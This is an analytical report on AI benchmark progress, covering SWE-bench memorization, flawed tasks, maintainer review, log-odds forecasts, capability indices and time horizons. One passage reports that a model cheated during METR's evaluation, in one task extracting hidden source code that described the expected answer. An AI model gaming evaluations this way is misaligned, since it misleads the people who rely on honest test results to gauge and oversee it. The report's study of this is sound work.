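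The probe did not include o3, so it provides little direct evidence about the 67.3-point gain. Exposure to the projects is not enough for a high score, since Claude 2 scored low despite very likely having trained on much of the same public code. Claude 2 also did about as well on issues from 2023 onwards as on older ones. Larger models may memorize more, though.

A model that had memorized the gold patches would reproduce the function names that the flawed tasks leave unstated, and pass. But o3 did not reliably pass these 82 tasks. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because OpenAI's selection excluded any flawed tasks that o3 solved every time.

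### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If no system could pass the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 and failed 15. Even if all 15 failures were on flawed tasks, it would still have passed 67 of the 82.

Memory is the explanation with the most direct evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had not necessarily memorized the patch, and a human Django expert might know the same detail, but it is still information from after the date of the task.

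However, the three models that OpenAI probed scored only about 75% to 76% in Vals AI's tests. Memorizing some patches did not lift them above the ceiling. If memorization is the main reason for the 97.0% score, the newest models must have memorized far more patches than those three did. OpenAI's probe came too early to cover the newest models.

Lucky guesses can't explain much. A model with an even chance of guessing each unstated requirement would pass about 41 of the 82 flawed tasks, and passing 67 would be nearly six standard deviations above that. To pass 67, it would need to guess right about four times in five, which would mean the requirements aren't very well hidden. Some may be easy to infer. The Pylint tests also import a function called `get_visibility`, so a programmer who follows the project's naming style could naturally choose `get_annotation`.

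Many of the flawed tasks may therefore be hard rather than impossible, in which case a score above 83.6% was always possible. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and its selection included tasks that o3 had solved in some runs but not others.

A system might also look up the human fix during the test. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Vals AI describes its test environments as isolated but does not say whether it removes the later history.

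The scores seem most likely to reflect a mixture of memory and inference, but we can't tell the proportions from them, even when the tasks are grouped by difficulty. GPT-5 solved 84% of the quickest tasks and 26% of those estimated to take one to four hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% and 100%. Memorization could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, but so could enough skill to solve nearly all of them.

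### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks take longer and come from both public and private codebases. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month, which is faster than the Index's gain on Verified.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken.

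The Pro audit also checked for tests that were too lenient. The Verified audit was unlikely to find these because it covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail. Lenient tests may partly explain why the best Pro score is as high as 80.3%. That score leaves about 144 failures, so the best system must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks.

Lenient tests seem to have had little effect on the 2024 Verified scores. *UTBoost* added tests written with the help of a language model and corrected the software that reads the results. The top score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and Claude 2's fell from 4.4% to 4.2%. This method catches only mistakes that the new tests cover, so the true effect could be larger.

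### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch must do more than pass the tests to be accepted into a real project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness.

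After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the acceptance rate was about 24 points below the benchmark score. Some patches had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' ability, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

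METR did not test Claude 2 or o3, but if maintainers rejected half of each model's passing patches, the 67.3-point gain would shrink to about 34 points, and o3 would still have solved about 16 times as many tasks as Claude 2. METR also found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This result is shaky, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

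The maintainers also checked some patches that had failed the tests. These patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This suggests that unfair tests are less common than OpenAI's audit indicates. But OpenAI had picked tasks that were difficult for o3, and METR's maintainers could reject a working fix because of its style.

AI-written code faces a further obstacle when reviewers know its source. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had passed automated checks and were labeled as human-made or AI-made. Respondents were less willing to accept the AI's changes without further explanation, even for routine work. The gap was largest for changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, where 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower than the human's and only 21 rated it higher.

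## What the gains could and could not forecast

Stanford HAI did not use the three gains to predict later scores, so the extrapolations below were calculated for this report. The simplest one adds each test's one-year gain to its latest score. MMMU would rise from 78.2% to 97.0% by the end of 2025, GPQA Diamond to 136.6% and SWE-bench Verified to 139.0%. Percentage points are the wrong unit for extrapolating these gains because no score can exceed 100%.

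### Extrapolating in log-odds

The odds of a score are the number of right answers per wrong one, and the log-odds are their logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. The scale has no upper limit, so a constant yearly gain brings a score ever closer to 100% without reaching it.

Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant. On MMMU, Gemini Ultra gave 1.46 right answers for every wrong one and o1 gave 3.59, or 2.45 times as many. Multiplying by 2.45 again gives 8.8 right answers for every wrong one, a score of 90%.

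| Test | Starting odds | Odds a year later | Multiplied by | Extrapolated score | Best score around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 1.46 | 3.59 | 2.45 | 90% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.63 | 7.13 | 11 | 99% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.046 | 2.53 | 55 | 99% | 80.9% |

All three extrapolations were too high. The one for MMMU was off by less than two points, even though the actual score dates from February 2026. The one for SWE-bench was off by 18 points. It implied that the best system would fail about four of the 500 tasks, but it failed about 95.

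A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the year between them was typical. 2024 was atypical because reasoning models arrived at the end of it. The method also doubles any sampling error in the later score. For MMMU, sampling error alone gives the forecast a 95% range of 86% to 93%, which includes the real result. For GPQA Diamond, the range is 97.0% to 99.5%, which excludes the real result, so sampling error doesn't explain that miss.

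Part of the SWE-bench gain came from giving models tools, which developers could do only once. If the extrapolation starts instead from the 22.4% that GPT-4 scored with SWE-agent, it falls to 96%, still 15 points too high.

Faulty questions cause a different problem, because the formula assumes that 100% is attainable. If the 82 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI found flawed were all impossible, scores would be capped at 83.6%, and the same method would predict 83.5%, less than three points from the actual score. The forecast would have been close even though the cap was wrong, since Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% in 2026.

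### What forecasters predicted

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used many more data points. It first fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The line predicts a future model's rating from its release date. The paper then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores.

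This method was chosen after six were tested on 38 existing models. Each was fitted to older models and used to predict the scores of newer ones. Predicting a rating from the date, then a score from the rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. A method that replaced the ratings with a summary of benchmark scores did slightly better, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

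The forecasts for January 2026 were 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best available scaffolds and 54% with a simple one. The best published score was 80.9%, six points below the higher forecast. The lower forecast was about 23 points too low, as Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler scaffold than the one assumed. Good scaffolding was expected to add 33 points but added only about four. The central forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. A model first reached that score between February and September 2026.

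The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict end-of-2025 scores on five benchmarks. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts and the outcomes from Epoch AI's analysis. Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld uses simple computer chores, and FrontierMath uses extremely hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench covers machine-learning research, and a score of 1 on it matches the level of human experts.

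| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffolds | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (ordinary scaffolds) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both sets of forecasts were too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. The survey median was also too low on OSWorld and almost exact on the other two. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach the expert level on RE-Bench in about December 2026, a year later than it did, although the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the new reasoning models.

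The SWE-bench overestimate is harder to explain. Some respondents had reasoned that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve and that developers were optimizing for this test. Epoch AI considered both arguments sound and found no convincing reason for the shortfall. Impossible tasks do not fully explain it, since 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted that OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, which raised the best known SWE-bench score from 55.0% to 71.7%. Respondents who started from the older number would have tended to predict lower scores, yet the median forecast was still too high.

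### Joining benchmarks into one index

A saturated test can't support a long forecast, and a new test has no history. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their scores on B link A to C. The statistical model is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

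where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds as $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$. They rise linearly with capability, but each test has its own slope, $\alpha_b$. A test whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. AI may therefore have progressed at similar speeds in the three areas even though the odds on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench rose by very different amounts.

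The scale also suggests that the extrapolations overshot partly because the "one-year" gains on GPQA and SWE-bench contained much more than a year's progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on average. They put Claude 2 at 1.40, GPT-4 at 1.60 and o3 at 2.51. At the average rate, GPT-4 to o3 is about 20 months of progress, and Claude 2 to o3 is two years. Spreading the GPQA gain over the 21 months between GPT-4 and o3 lowers the extrapolated score from 99% to 97%.

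Ho and colleagues checked their trend by extrapolating it from September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. Extrapolating a steady trend left out this acceleration, while extrapolating the one-year gains would have meant assuming that the faster pace was normal.

Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

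The main objection is that a single number can't describe a model's ability. Lee's ranking reverses for software engineering alone, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra scores 164. SWE-bench Verified fits the common scale poorly for the same reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than the index predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Combining tests also doesn't remove their faults, so if developers train for many of the same benchmarks, the index will rise along with the scores.

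### Measuring the length of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This figure doesn't mean the model worked for almost five hours, or that it could do every shorter task.

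A time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep growing after a test with a fixed top score has saturated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the leading models' time horizon had reached about one working week by November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months.

Ho and colleagues compared how well several measures predicted METR's time horizons. Their combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and GPQA Diamond's log-odds explained 75%. SWE-bench Verified, which showed the largest of the three gains in points, did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. But few models had both a SWE-bench score and a time horizon, so this result could change with more data.

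Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Well-defined software tasks leave out much of what makes a week of office work difficult, such as unclear goals and working with other people. A "one-week" model might therefore fail at most jobs that take a week.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement has also become harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

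A more basic objection applies to every measure here. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of change. Progress across the same models can look like a straight line or a curve depending on whether it is measured in percentage points, log-odds or time horizons. Without a reason to prefer one of these units, the claim that progress is accelerating partly reflects the choice of unit.

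### Are new tests falling faster?

The 2025 edition said in a heading that AI was mastering new benchmarks faster than ever. The table shows the factor by which the odds of the best score grew in each period, counting o3's results as 2024. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules a system has to discover for itself.

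| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to September or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 2.5 | 2.1 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 11 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| FrontierMath | 15 (2% to 24%) | 2.2 (24% to 40.7%) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 6.4 (8.8% to 38.3%) | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | – | – | over 370 (under 1% to 79%) |

The period for Humanity's Last Exam runs from the 2025 edition of the AI Index to the 2026 edition, and the MMMU score for 2025 comes from February 2026.

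By this measure, progress on all four older tests was slower in 2025 than in 2024, so the claim was a fair description of 2024 but a poor guide to the next year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved more, but the test was new.

In 2026, scores on some tests rose extremely fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, every leading model scored below 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered a model that had reached 79% by November. OpenAI had already announced 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but MindStudio points out that this run used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart had no such help, so the 79% is a better comparison with the March scores.

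Part of this speed comes from how people choose tests. Designers choose tasks just beyond current models, because a test that every model passes is useless and one that no model will pass for ten years attracts little attention. Some questions are also included because current models happened to fail them, and the next models will get some of those right without being much better. Reports then feature the tests with large gains and drop the saturated ones. Even if AI improved at a constant rate, this process would regularly produce large one-year jumps.

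Ho and colleagues' common scale partly avoids the selection problem, because it includes an estimate of how hard each test is. On that scale, the rate of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is better evidence of acceleration than a list of saturated tests, but it is far from conclusive, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

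*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation across 60 text-only benchmarks. It compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected measurement error, and classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evidently, a benchmark can become highly saturated within two years. But the study covered a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether new benchmarks saturate faster today than they did in 2020.

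Their threshold is also easy to meet. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, which greatly inflates the estimated error. With scores around 95%, GPQA Diamond would count as highly saturated if its top five models were within about five points of each other. Under the ordinary formula, they would have to be within about 1.3 points. The index can also be high when all the models are equally bad, so 29 is probably too many if saturation means scores close to the maximum.

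Keeping test questions private did not seem to help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests held up better, as expected from their smaller sampling errors.

### Scores and useful work

A forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about what AI will do for people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests AI on freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. When the test launched, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. GPT-5.5 did so on 6.3%, although it scored 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified. These two results are compatible because many of the projects involve design rather than code, but they show that a high coding score implies little about other paid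 work.

Epoch AI staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They attributed the gap between benchmarks and useful work partly to the preference for easily graded tasks and partly to developers training for the tests.

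In November 2026 Epoch AI tested newer versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its capabilities index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The 17-point gap is large but imprecise, because one complete failure among the 11 tasks would lower a model's average by nine points.

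Benchmarks don't always overstate how useful AI is, though. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant, who published a personal scorecard on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also forecast far too little revenue, despite being somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores.
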